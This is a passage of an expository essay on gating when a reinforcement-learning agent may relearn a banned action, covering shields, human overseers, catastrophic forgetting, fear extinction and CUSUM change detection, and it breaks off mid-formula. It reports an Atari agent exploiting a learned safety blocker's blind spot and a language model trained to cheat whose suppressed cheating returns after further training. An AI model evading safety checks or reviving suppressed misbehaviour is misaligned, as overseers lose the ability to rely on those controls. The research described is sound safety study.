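# Detecting environment change before an agent relearns a forbidden action

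## Forbidden actions in a world that can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from the rewards its actions bring. Some of these actions do harm. Designers have several ways to stop the agent from taking an action they find harmful, but all of them rely on evidence about the world as it was at the time. If the world later changes, the action may become safe. The agent can't find this out directly without retrying the action, but retrying it too readily repeats the harm.

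A forbidden action here is one that the agent has learned to avoid, or that people have penalised or blocked, because it did harm or seemed likely to. One way to handle such actions when the environment can change is a gate, a rule that keeps the action out of use until a statistical test indicates that the environment has changed. The agent may then begin relearning, which means taking the action again and updating its behaviour based on the results.

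### Agents, rewards and exploration

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action according to its policy, the rule that maps states to actions. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 received 15 steps away counts as 0.86.

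The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, defines it with four objects: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state. If there is only one state, the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, and the model is called a bandit. The name comes from slot machines, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate.

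Take a warehouse robot that carries goods between two levels and can go by a ramp or by a longer way round. The robot is imaginary and its figures are round ones. Crossing the ramp saves 1 unit compared with the long way, and a fall costs 100. If p is the probability of a fall, and the long way counts as 0, a crossing is worth

1 − 100p

on average. While the surface is worn, p is 0.2, a crossing is worth −19, and the operator bans the robot from the ramp. Then a crew resurfaces it. Now p is 0.001 and a crossing is worth +0.9. The two routes break even at p = 0.01, and that figure can double as the safety limit: the ramp counts as safe when its fall probability is below 0.01. A real operator might well want a stricter limit, particularly if people walk underneath.

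The robot does not know p. It has to estimate what a crossing is worth from the crossings it has made, and the simplest estimate is the average reward so far. McGill University's *Multi-arm Bandits* (2026), a set of course slides, gives the average in a form that needs no stored history:

new estimate = old estimate + (1/n) × (latest reward − old estimate)

where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action. Suppose the robot crossed the worn ramp ten times and fell twice. Its estimate is −19. After the resurfacing it would need 190 crossings without a fall to bring that average up to zero. Replacing 1/n with a constant step of 0.1, which gives recent rewards more weight and suits a changing world better, cuts the number to 29. But either formula runs only when the robot crosses. If it never crosses, the estimate stays at −19 for good.

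The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an action that does not look best to check whether it is better than it seems. According to the slides, exploration is necessary in a changing world even when rewards contain no randomness, because a rejected action may have become better than the preferred one. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) similarly contrasts fixed environments, where an agent picks poor actions less and less often, with changing ones, where it has to explore more aggressively.

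Following that advice leads to large losses when the action is forbidden. In a common scheme, the agent chooses at random on, say, one trip in ten. With two routes, the robot then takes the ramp on at least 5% of its trips. On the worn surface, it falls about once every hundred trips and loses an average of 0.95 per trip until the crew comes.

### What can change, and how fast

The classical guarantees that reinforcement learning converges to the best policy assume, as Padakandla notes, that the transition function P and the reward function R do not vary over time. An environment where either one changes is non-stationary. Padakandla models it as a series of Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different transition and reward functions, and calls the times when one process switches to the next change-points. The model can change at every step or never, which is the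 stationary case. Much of the theory covers piecewise-stationary environments, which stay constant between a limited number of abrupt changes at unknown times.

Separating harm from reward is useful for safety. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) lets the dynamics, the reward and a separate safety cost vary with the operating context. A change in any of them can affect whether crossing a ramp is worthwhile. Resurfacing the ramp changes the dynamics because the same wheels slip less often on the same slope. A new lift that makes the long way just as quick changes the reward because crossing no longer saves time. Netting under the ramp changes the safety cost. If it cuts the safety cost of a fall from 100 to 2, a crossing is worth +0.6 even though the robot falls as often as before, and the break-even fall probability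 rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The gate's threshold can therefore change along with the fall probability it estimates.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) gives a longer list of what can change. A sensor may change, or the meaning of an action may, so that the old command for "up the ramp" now sends the robot somewhere else. The survey covers agents that adapt without changing their parameters, but its classification also applies here. It describes every change by what changes, how the change unfolds over time, and how visible it is to the agent. Visibility matters a great deal here, because a new surface is a much easier problem when a work order announces it than when only a crossing would reveal it.

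*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abrupt changes, gradual changes in which old and new conditions overlap for a while, incremental changes that pass through intermediate stages, and recurring changes. An overnight resurfacing is abrupt. If the crew replaces the ramp panel by panel and the robot sometimes meets the old surface and sometimes the new, the change is gradual. A surface that wears down month by month is changing incrementally. Ice that comes back every winter is a recurring change, and it calls for a gate that can close again. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly modelled change as a series of abrupt task switches. It instead lets the dynamics drift with a hidden parameter that follows something like a noisy sine wave, so there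 is no single change-point to find.

Cossu and colleagues also distinguish real drift, where the right answer to a familiar situation changes, from virtual drift, where new situations appear but the old answers still hold. If the operator moves the robot to another wing of the warehouse, nearly everything in its data will look different, but the old ramp will be just as slippery.

Most authors call a bandit non-stationary when its reward distribution changes over time, but *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) shows that the same bandit can meet or fail this definition depending on how it is described. In the paper's example, one action gives a reward with probability 0.8, and another has a reward probability that is set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip at every step. One can say that the second action's distribution keeps changing, or that it gives a reward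 half the time and never changes, and the agent's experience is identical either way. Similarly, if ice forms on a ramp at random on one night in five and the robot always falls on ice, one can say that the hazard changes daily or that there is a constant 0.2 chance of a fall. Liu and colleagues want a definition that classifies any two bandits the same way if an agent could not tell them apart. I think the practical lesson for a gate is only that a lucky run of dry days on that ramp is no reason to lift the ban.

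### How an action comes to be suppressed

An agent may stop taking an action simply because it went badly. For example, after a robot falls twice on a ramp, its estimate of the ramp's value drops to −19 and it takes the long way. This is learned avoidance, and nothing outside the agent enforces it. The avoided action becomes a suppressed behaviour, which the agent once showed but no longer does, though what it learned may still be stored. Suppressed behaviours sometimes return even when no change in the world justifies them.

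Designers can also add a penalty during training. In Tomashevskiy's version, the agent maximises its reward minus a weighted safety loss, where the weight sets how much safety counts. Suppose the operator subtracts an extra 50 from the robot's reward for every crossing. A crossing then scores −69 on the worn surface and −49.1 on the new one. Under learned avoidance, enough good crossings would eventually correct the robot's estimate, but this penalty is the same on both surfaces and stays until somebody removes it.

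An external block stops the action before it reaches the environment. The block is usually a shield, a function that assigns 1 to each permitted pair of state and action and 0 to each prohibited one. The shield removes the prohibited actions from the policy's options and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If no actions remain, a default policy takes over. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a shield that learns from catastrophic mistakes. Whenever an agent makes one, the system records the state and action in a table, and no agent using the table can repeat that mistake.

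The experiments used a small grid world with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for stepping into lava. The shielded agent never repeated a mistake, and it was the only one to settle reliably on the best policy. Every other algorithm repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes, and the most cautious of them ended up hardly moving. Ten agents sharing a single table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables. The grid world is a toy domain and each result averages five runs, but the mechanism is simple enough that the no-repeat property follows from the design.

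The same actions are catastrophic in every environment in the series, so a correct table entry stays correct. Shperberg and colleagues warn that an error in a shield can rule out good, safe actions. After the resurfacing, the entry for the ramp is such an error, and a shared table spreads it to the whole fleet. They also suggest deleting rarely encountered entries to save memory, but this would lift the ban on the ramp because no robot had been near it lately, whether or not its surface was safe.

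An overseer can both block an action and penalize the agent for trying it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava worth −200. A human overseer intercepts any move into the lava, leaves the agent on its square and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent is not told that a human intervened, so its data include a penalty for a disaster that never happened. If the lava cooled, the agent would still receive this penalty whenever it tried to enter, until the overseer stopped intercepting.

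Abel and colleagues prove that an overseer can block bad actions without ever blocking the best one, if the overseer's estimates of the actions' values are all accurate to within a margin β. The agent's choices then fall short of the best by at most 4β. An overseer who still values a crossing at −19 after resurfacing is wrong by 19.9, so the guarantee no longer applies unless β was at least that large.

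*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that most safe reinforcement learning methods assume a stationary environment and safety constraints known in advance. Researchers who do study outdated constraints tend to focus on limits that no longer protect anyone. Tomashevskiy's main case is a policy that keeps satisfying such a limit. The banned ramp presents the opposite problem, because the ban remains after the danger has gone.

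### The gate and its two errors

The gate uses the available evidence to determine whether the robot may start relearning the ramp. It can fail by opening while the ramp is still dangerous or by staying shut when the ramp is safe.

| | Ramp still worn (p = 0.2) | Ramp resurfaced (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate opens | −19 per crossing | +0.9 per crossing |
| Gate stays shut | 0 | 0, with 0.9 forgone per trip |

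Wrongly opening the ramp loses about 21 times as much per trip as wrongly keeping it shut. Let q be the probability, given the present evidence, that the ramp is the resurfaced one. A single crossing is worth 0.9q − 19(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above roughly 0.955. A crossing also yields information, and a ramp that proves safe will save time for years, which is a reason to lower this threshold. If a fall could injure someone, that is a reason to raise it.

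Opening the gate too early is also easier to notice than keeping it shut too long, because the robot falls after five crossings on average. If the gate stays shut too long, the goods still arrive by the long route, and no record shows the 0.9 lost per trip.

A gate of this kind has four parts, which work in order:

1. Data. A robot that keeps off the ramp collects no crossings, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere: wheel slip on nearby floors, camera images, maintenance records. This may not be enough. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) studies changes that leave everything the agent observes under its current policy exactly as before.
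2. A detector. This is the statistical test, which raises an alarm when recent data no longer fit the old pattern. It can raise a false alarm, when nothing has changed, and after a real change it needs some time to respond, the detection delay.
3. A judgement of safety. An alarm is evidence of change, and a ramp whose fall probability has gone from 0.2 to 0.4 has changed too. Someone or something still has to estimate the new probability and compare it with the limit of 0.01.
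4. A staged retrial. The robot goes back to the ramp slowly and without a load, under supervision, with the long way as its fallback. A handful of good crossings proves little at this point, since even on the worn surface the robot would manage five in a row about one time in three.

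## How suppressed actions return without cause, or stay suppressed too long

Without a gate, only the agent's training keeps it from taking a forbidden action, and that training can fail. If the agent keeps learning, it may drift back to the action even though the environment has not changed. It may also have learned to avoid the action so well that it keeps doing so long after the danger has gone.

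### Return without any change

The warehouse robot stores one number per route, so its estimate for the ramp doesn't change until the robot crosses it again. Many current agents instead store what they have learned in a neural network, where each update changes weights used in many situations. Training on what the agent encounters now can therefore overwrite what it learned about things it no longer encounters, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Knowledge of a danger is especially vulnerable because an agent that avoids the danger stops collecting examples of it.

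Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) came across the problem in *Trial without Error*, while testing human oversight of agents learning Atari games. They defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalised the agent for the attempt. A classifier called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person, then took over and stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders.

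Other agents received the same penalty, but nothing blocked their catastrophic actions once the human phase ended. In Pong the penalty was larger than the most an agent could win in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents avoided catastrophes most of the time, but their catastrophe rate levelled off above zero. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe, with learning on or off and with or without randomness in its choices.

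| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning rate set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Agent samples from its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Only the agent with neither learning nor randomness completely stopped attempting catastrophes. Removing only the randomness did not help. That agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every 13 episodes, which suggests forgetting rather than chance. Even after the ordinary agent had mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Freezing the network would suit a changing environment poorly, because the agent could no longer adapt.

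The block had weaknesses too. In Road Runner, losing a life on the first level counted as the catastrophe, but an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the level. After 16 million frames, one agent found a spot at the top of the screen where an early version of the Blocker failed to recognise the coming death, and deaths rose almost to the rate without a Blocker. Correcting labels for 20 minutes and then retraining cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A gate that relies on a learned classifier could miss some cases in the same way, and an agent that gains reward from those cases may find them by trial and error.

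Collecting the labels also takes longer as the agent gets safer. The Pong Blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. A new agent produced one every 166 observations, so at 0.8 seconds per observation, the person finished in about 4.4 hours. With a safer agent that attempted a catastrophe once every 100,000 observations, the same job would take 110 days.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied how deep Q-networks forget past disasters. These agents use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and typically train on a buffer of recent experience. Once the old disasters drop out of the buffer, nothing in the data discourages the agent from repeating them. In a toy game called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes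 past the edge. The player only needs to climb below a certain height and turn back above it. The network learns this quickly, but with further training it switches to always climbing, and the player goes over the edge.

Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state lies within a few steps of a catastrophe. It trains on equal shares of danger states and safe states, and keeps its stored danger states even when they become rare. The agent multiplies this probability by a fear factor λ and subtracts the result from the value it is learning. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, the agents scored more and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, also an Atari game, they scored more but lost lives about as often as before. Replaying old catastrophes more often, without a fear model,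 brought no improvement.

Lipton and colleagues prove that fear lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in the danger zone. This loss is small as long as the best policy rarely goes there. After the resurfacing, the robot's best policy goes over the ramp on every trip, so the bound allows a large loss. The old examples in the danger store also keep their labels indefinitely, which prevents forgetting but means the fear model continues to penalize dangers that no longer exist.

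The environment stayed the same in these experiments. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) changed it while keeping the same type of safety rule. In two of the paper's three benchmarks, a simulated running robot lost and regained legs every million steps while its speed limit stayed fixed. In the third, a robotic arm switched between closing a tap, pushing a button and shutting a drawer, and had to avoid tipping a coffee mug in its way. The paper tested eight algorithms, running each five times: one standard method, three with added safety constraints, two with added protection against forgetting, and two new combinations.

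No algorithm did well on everything. On the two-legged robot, the standard method (PPO) had a safety cost of 7,368 per task, where each step over the speed limit adds 1. A constrained method, CPO, reduced this to 496 but forgot the most. When it returned to a familiar task, its reward fell by 59% of the range it had learned. The best compromise was Safe EWC, one of the new combinations, which subtracts safety costs from the reward and resists changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks (elastic weight consolidation). Its safety cost was 393 and its forgetting was 18%, but it earned about a fifth less reward than PPO.

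Violations jumped when the task changed, even though the rule stayed the same. In the arm benchmark, CPO's costs spiked at the first switch from tap to button and again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided the spikes, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with CPO's 85%, so part of its good record comes from getting little done. Coursey and colleagues assumed that the agent knows when each task changes, so even perfect detection was not enough to prevent the violations.

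The other new method loosened the weights associated with past violations to help the agent unlearn unsafe habits. On the two-legged robot, its safety cost was 6,294, only slightly below the 6,423 it had without the loosening.

### Suppression is often not erasure

Animal experiments give the longest record of learned behaviour that disappears and comes back. A rat that hears a tone before each of several electric shocks learns to freeze at the tone. If the experimenter then plays the tone repeatedly without shocks, the freezing fades (extinction). But the fear often returns. It can come back after a long enough delay (spontaneous recovery), after a shock on its own (reinstatement), or when the rat leaves the place where extinction happened (renewal). The same goes for actions that once earned a reward. According to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*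 (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025), animals suppress an extinguished behaviour without unlearning it, and they resume it rapidly once the reward is back.

One explanation is that the animal learns about two different situations. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a formal model, in which the rat assumes that a hidden state of affairs, called a latent cause, produces the tones and shocks. When the shocks suddenly stop, the rat infers a new, safe cause and attaches the new learning to it, so what it learned about the dangerous cause doesn't change.

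Before each trial, the model gives every possible cause a weight:

weight of an old cause = b + the sum of exp(−k × time since the trial) over all trials assigned to that cause

weight of a new cause = α

The prior probability of each cause is its weight divided by the total. Causes that have been active more often and more recently have higher prior probabilities, and b keeps the probability above zero even for a cause that has long been inactive.

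Song and colleagues use α = 0.2, k = 0.1 and b = 0.1. Suppose a rat has three trials with shocks and, 100 time units later, ten trials without, spaced one unit apart. One unit after the last trial, the safe cause has a weight of 6.11, the dangerous cause 0.10 and a new cause 0.20, so the dangerous cause has a probability of 1.6%. After another 100 units with no trials, the weights are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, and the probability of the dangerous cause is 25%. With the model's learning rules added, the rat's estimate of the chance of a shock when it hears the tone rises from about 2% to about 24%, only because time has passed.

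The account also predicts that extinction will last longer if the shocks become gradually rarer, because the rat should infer that the old cause is still active and update it. Gershman and colleagues had tested this on rats, and fear returned less after gradual extinction than after abrupt extinction. It also returned less than in a third group, which received the same number of shocks at an increasing rate, although the two schedules differed in only two trials. Song and colleagues' model needed several added assumptions to reproduce the ranking of the three groups, and it does not reproduce the exact amount of freezing.

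Because a ban is abrupt, if a learner infers causes in this way, it will treat the overnight closure of the ramp as a new environment and keep its old habit for the environment with the ramp. Some reinforcement learning systems do this by design, storing a policy for each environment that may recur. Others have no explicit store, but experiments on language models suggest that ordinary neural networks can also keep suppressed behaviour.

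Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. They then deleted half the rules and continued training on sequences that used only the rest. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they could still interpret those rules, and their internal representations hardly changed.

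Suppression and erasure run at different speeds because they have different causes. Training pushes steadily against the deleted rules, so the relevant weights move a distance proportional to ηt after t steps at learning rate η. The stored representations decay only through random noise in the updates, which accumulates as η√t. If the learning rate is ten times smaller, suppression takes ten times as long and erasure a hundred times as long. A strong enough explicit pull towards the original weights preserved the deleted rules' representations throughout the run. Elastic weight consolidation exerts a similar pull, so using it to protect an agent's useful skills may also preserve the habit its designers wanted to remove.

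Luo and colleagues measured relearning by restoring the full grammar and counting the steps until the deleted rules reappeared at nearly their original rate. In the long period between suppression and erasure, the networks relearned rules at the three upper levels faster than a new network learned them, and the advantage was larger at higher levels. They relearned bottom-level rules more slowly than a new network, which learns them within very few steps. This comparison rests on a single run. Relearning took longer after longer suppression training, even while the representations were still intact.

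A model trained on mixed English and French text gave a similar result. When its training continued in English only, it stopped writing French well before step 100. Its French recovered almost immediately if bilingual training resumed at step 100, but if that training resumed at step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as teaching French to a model trained only on English. Reminders alone had less effect on networks than they have on rats. In the grammar experiment, a network given half a sequence containing deleted rules still completed it almost entirely with permitted ones.

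Luo and colleagues used supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. They first taught a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. They then suppressed the cheating in several ways and trained the model further, either on unrelated reasoning problems or on more examples of cheating. The table shows the cheating rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. Among questions the model answers correctly without the hint, the cheating rate is the share where it switches to the planted wrong answer when the hint is there.

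| Suppression method | Right after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| Reinforcement learning from half-finished cheats (PEARL) | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Before suppression, the model cheated at a rate of 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples. In the first two cases, a dataset of the same size brought back about half of the cheating and left the rate above the 26.1% of the original model, which had not been taught to cheat. The cheating rate also roughly doubled after training that contained no cheating.

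PEARL, the method He and colleagues propose, starts some of its training partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. This made the suppression last longer in most of their tests, but on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, supervised training suppressed cheating more durably than PEARL when the model was trained on 2,000 cheating examples. How well a behaviour stays suppressed depends on the method used to suppress it, and a low rate when tested doesn't predict this well. Supervised training and GRPO started less than a percentage point apart on the cheating task. They also started close together on a different fault, a general tendency to give harmful advice, but after 18,000 examples of the training that had caused the fault, the rate had risen from 3.8% to 14.8% for supervised training and from 3.2% to 6.3% for GRPO.

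All this makes a gate's false alarms more harmful. A robot that had to learn the ramp from nothing would use it rarely at first. One that still has its old habit stored may return to using the ramp for every trip after a few good crossings, which can easily happen by luck on the worn surface. At 20 trips a day, one day of the revived habit there loses 380 on average and causes about four falls, while a single test crossing loses 19 on average. None of these experiments put a gate in front of a physical action, so how fast a robot would relapse is a guess. But I would not plan on a slow return, because the results from both rats and language models suggest a fast one.

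### Staying away too long

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March called this kind of bias the "hot stove effect". A learner keeps choosing the options it overrates and so discovers its mistake, but it avoids the options it underrates and so continues to underrate them.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias persists even if the learner tries the option less often instead of giving it up. In his example, payoffs vary around a true mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive or once more if it is negative. The first two tries therefore make up two thirds of the final average after a bad start, but only a sixth after a good one. Across many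 learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of the final averages are negative. If a bad start leads to no further tries, as under a ban, the same formula gives a mean of −0.235. Learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule are right on average, but in Denrell's normal case most of them still end up with estimates below the expected value they started from.

The imbalance is greater for the ramp. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a ramp in good condition, with a fall probability of 0.001, and each crosses ten times. About ten of them will fall, put the value of a crossing at −9 and stop crossing for good. Now suppose all the ramps are worn. About 107 robots will complete ten crossings without falling and will think the ramp is safe, but they will keep crossing and soon learn otherwise. A gate that requires evidence of change doesn't help the ten robots that fell in the first group,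 because their ramps were safe all along and there is no change to detect.

When the environment changes, old evidence can outweigh new evidence for a long time. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, call this belief inertia and work out how much regret it can cause. Regret is the expected reward the agent misses by not always taking the action that is best at the time. Their setting is a bandit with K actions, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, in which the rewards change at most once.

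The simplest algorithm they examine, explore-then-commit, tries each action m times and then sticks with the one that has the best average. If m is at most T/K, its regret can reach at least T − m after a single change. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, with m = 10 and T = 1,000. For the first 20 rounds A gives a reward of 0 and B gives 1, so the ten tries of A add 10 to the regret. In round 21 the rewards swap, just after the agent has committed to B. It gets nothing for the remaining 980 rounds, while A would have given 1 each time. The total regret is 990, or T − m. Exploring for longer does not help in the worst case, because the change can also come later.

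Banning an action after a trial period is a form of explore-then-commit. The theorem describes the worst timing and the largest possible swing in rewards, so an ordinary ban will usually lose less reward.

Occasional exploration weakens the result only somewhat. An epsilon-greedy agent picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best average so far. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that its worst-case regret over T rounds is at least T/8 for every value of ε. In their construction, one action always pays 1/2, while another pays 0 in roughly the first half of the run and 1 in the second. If the agent has collected B zeros from the second action by the time of the change, it needs B ones before that action's average reaches 1/2. Until then, it picks that action only at random. It makes random picks no more often after the change than before, so over an equally long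 stretch it has at least an even chance of not collecting enough ones. A higher ε produces ones sooner but also more zeros beforehand. With two actions, 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, the worst-case regret is at least 137.

One fix is to discard old data, as sliding-window UCB does by using only the last τ rounds. It also adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried in that time. Mendelson and Tadmor show that its worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), whatever the window, although other algorithms achieve about T^(1/2) in the same setting. With a long window, old data still slows the agent's response to change, while a short window makes the agent keep retesting inferior actions even when nothing has changed. If one of those actions is forbidden, each retest carries the full risk of harm. With a window of 1,000 trips, the robot would go back up the worn ramp at least once every 1,000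 trips, whether or not anyone had touched the surface.

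## How a change detector works and what its errors cost

A change detector could make such retests by the robot unnecessary if some other source of data changes when the ramp does. Suppose the operator fits the ramp with a grip sensor that takes one reading a minute, whether or not anything crosses. The readings have a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 on the worn surface and 1 on a new one. The detector has to raise an alarm soon after the mean shifts and rarely before.

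The simplest method, the Shewhart chart, compares each reading with a fixed limit and ignores all earlier readings. With a limit of 3.72, it gives a false alarm on the worn surface once in 10,000 readings on average. But only about one in 300 readings from the new surface exceeds the limit, so the alarm comes about five hours late. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, attribute this weakness to the chart ignoring the information in past readings.

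### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the statistician Ewan Page proposed a detector that uses the past readings, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It scores each reading x by its log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the reading is after the change and before it:

ℓ(x) = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

Here f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities of the readings before and after the change. For the grip sensor, the score is x − ½. A reading of 2.1 scores 1.6, which is evidence for a new surface, and a reading of −0.8 scores −1.3, which is evidence against one. The average score is −½ on the worn surface and +½ on the new one.

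If the change came at reading k, the evidence for it is the sum of all scores from k onwards. Nobody knows k, so CUSUM takes the largest of these sums over every possible k, or 0 if they are all negative. It doesn't have to recompute them each minute. Either the best starting point so far is still the best, and the new score simply joins the total, or the total has dropped below zero and it is better to start again. This gives the recursion

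W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ(x_t)), with W₀ = 0

and the alarm sounds when W_t reaches a threshold b. If the first five readings are 0.3, −0.8, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1, the scores are −0.2, −1.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.6, and W goes 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.9.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, and the effect is exponential. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^b readings. The reason is easier to see in a close relative of CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts test. For every possible starting point this test multiplies the likelihood ratios f₁(x)/f₀(x) of the readings since then, and it adds up the products where CUSUM would keep only the largest. Its total also has a recursion:

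R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t), with R₀ = 0

While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio averages 1, so R grows by 1 per reading on average. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* uses this to approximate the mean time to a false alarm. A test that stops when R reaches e^b runs for at least e^b readings on average before a false alarm. CUSUM uses the largest of the positive terms that R adds up, which can't exceed their sum, so CUSUM with threshold b can't stop any sooner.

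After a real change, W climbs at the average score under the new distribution. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D(f₁‖f₀). It measures how much evidence one reading supplies on average, in units called nats, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For two normal distributions with variance σ² and means Δ apart, it equals Δ²/(2σ²), which is ½ for the grip sensor. As *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the rule, the detector needs a fixed amount of evidence before it stops and gains D nats with each reading, so to a first approximation

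delay ≈ b / D(f₁‖f₀)

At b = 9.2, false alarms on the ramp come at least 10,000 readings apart on average, and the delay is about 18 readings. At b = 13.8, they come at least a million readings apart, and the delay is about 28. With one reading a minute, the higher b reduces false alarms from about one a week to one in almost two years, but detection takes about ten minutes longer.

These figures are good approximations. The delay bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* adds a constant, 4.2 readings for this sensor, so the average delay at b = 9.2 is at most 22.6 readings. The guarantee on false alarms is conservative. David Siegmund's approximation, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses for its simplicity, puts the true average time to a false alarm at about 64,000 readings. An operator who accepts an average of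 10,000 could lower the threshold to 7.4 and shorten the average delay by nearly four readings.

It is hard to do much better with a more sophisticated test. Xie and colleagues give a lower bound of log γ / D on any detector's delay when false alarms are rare, where γ is the mean time to a false alarm. CUSUM is exactly optimal when the criterion is average delay under the worst possible change time and the worst possible run of earlier readings. Moshe Pollak's milder criterion averages over the earlier readings and takes only the worst change time. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) solves this version for any required γ. In simulations with γ = 10 and a shift in the mean of normally distributed data, the new rules improved on the best Shiryaev–Roberts variant by at most about 2%, far less than the difference made by the threshold and the size of the shift.

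The size of the shift matters because the divergence depends on its square. If resurfacing moved the mean reading by only 0.1, D would be 0.005 and the delay at b = 9.2 would be about 1,840 readings, or 31 hours. In a sample run from Xie and colleagues with a shift of this size at reading 500, CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 readings after the change, but with a threshold of 1 it raised a false alarm at reading 112. The delay formula also assumes that the change has a fixed size. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that the formula fails against an adversary who makes the change smaller as the threshold rises.

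### When the new distribution is unknown

CUSUM requires knowledge of f₁ as well as f₀. If the crew uses a cheaper coating and the mean reading rises only to 0.5, the score x − ½ averages zero, so W has no upward drift, and by Siegmund's approximation the alarm takes about 108 readings. At a mean of 0.3, it takes about 730. A CUSUM designed for the actual shift would take about 74 and 205 readings, respectively.

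The generalised likelihood ratio test, or GLR test, estimates the new mean from the data. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, build it from CUSUM in the case where only the old distribution is known. For the grip sensor, the detector does the following after every reading:

1. It picks a possible starting point and averages the m readings since then. This average, x̄, is the new mean that fits them best.
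2. It computes the evidence for a change to that mean, which comes to m × x̄² / 2.
3. It repeats this for every starting point and keeps the largest result.
4. It raises an alarm if the result reaches a threshold that rises slowly with the number of readings n.

Twenty readings that average 1 give 10 nats of evidence, as they would in CUSUM. But the GLR test chooses the mean after seeing the data, so chance fluctuations also look more convincing, and the threshold has to be higher. Huang and Veeravalli use

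3 log(1 + log n) + (5/4) log(3n^(3/2)/δ) + 11/2

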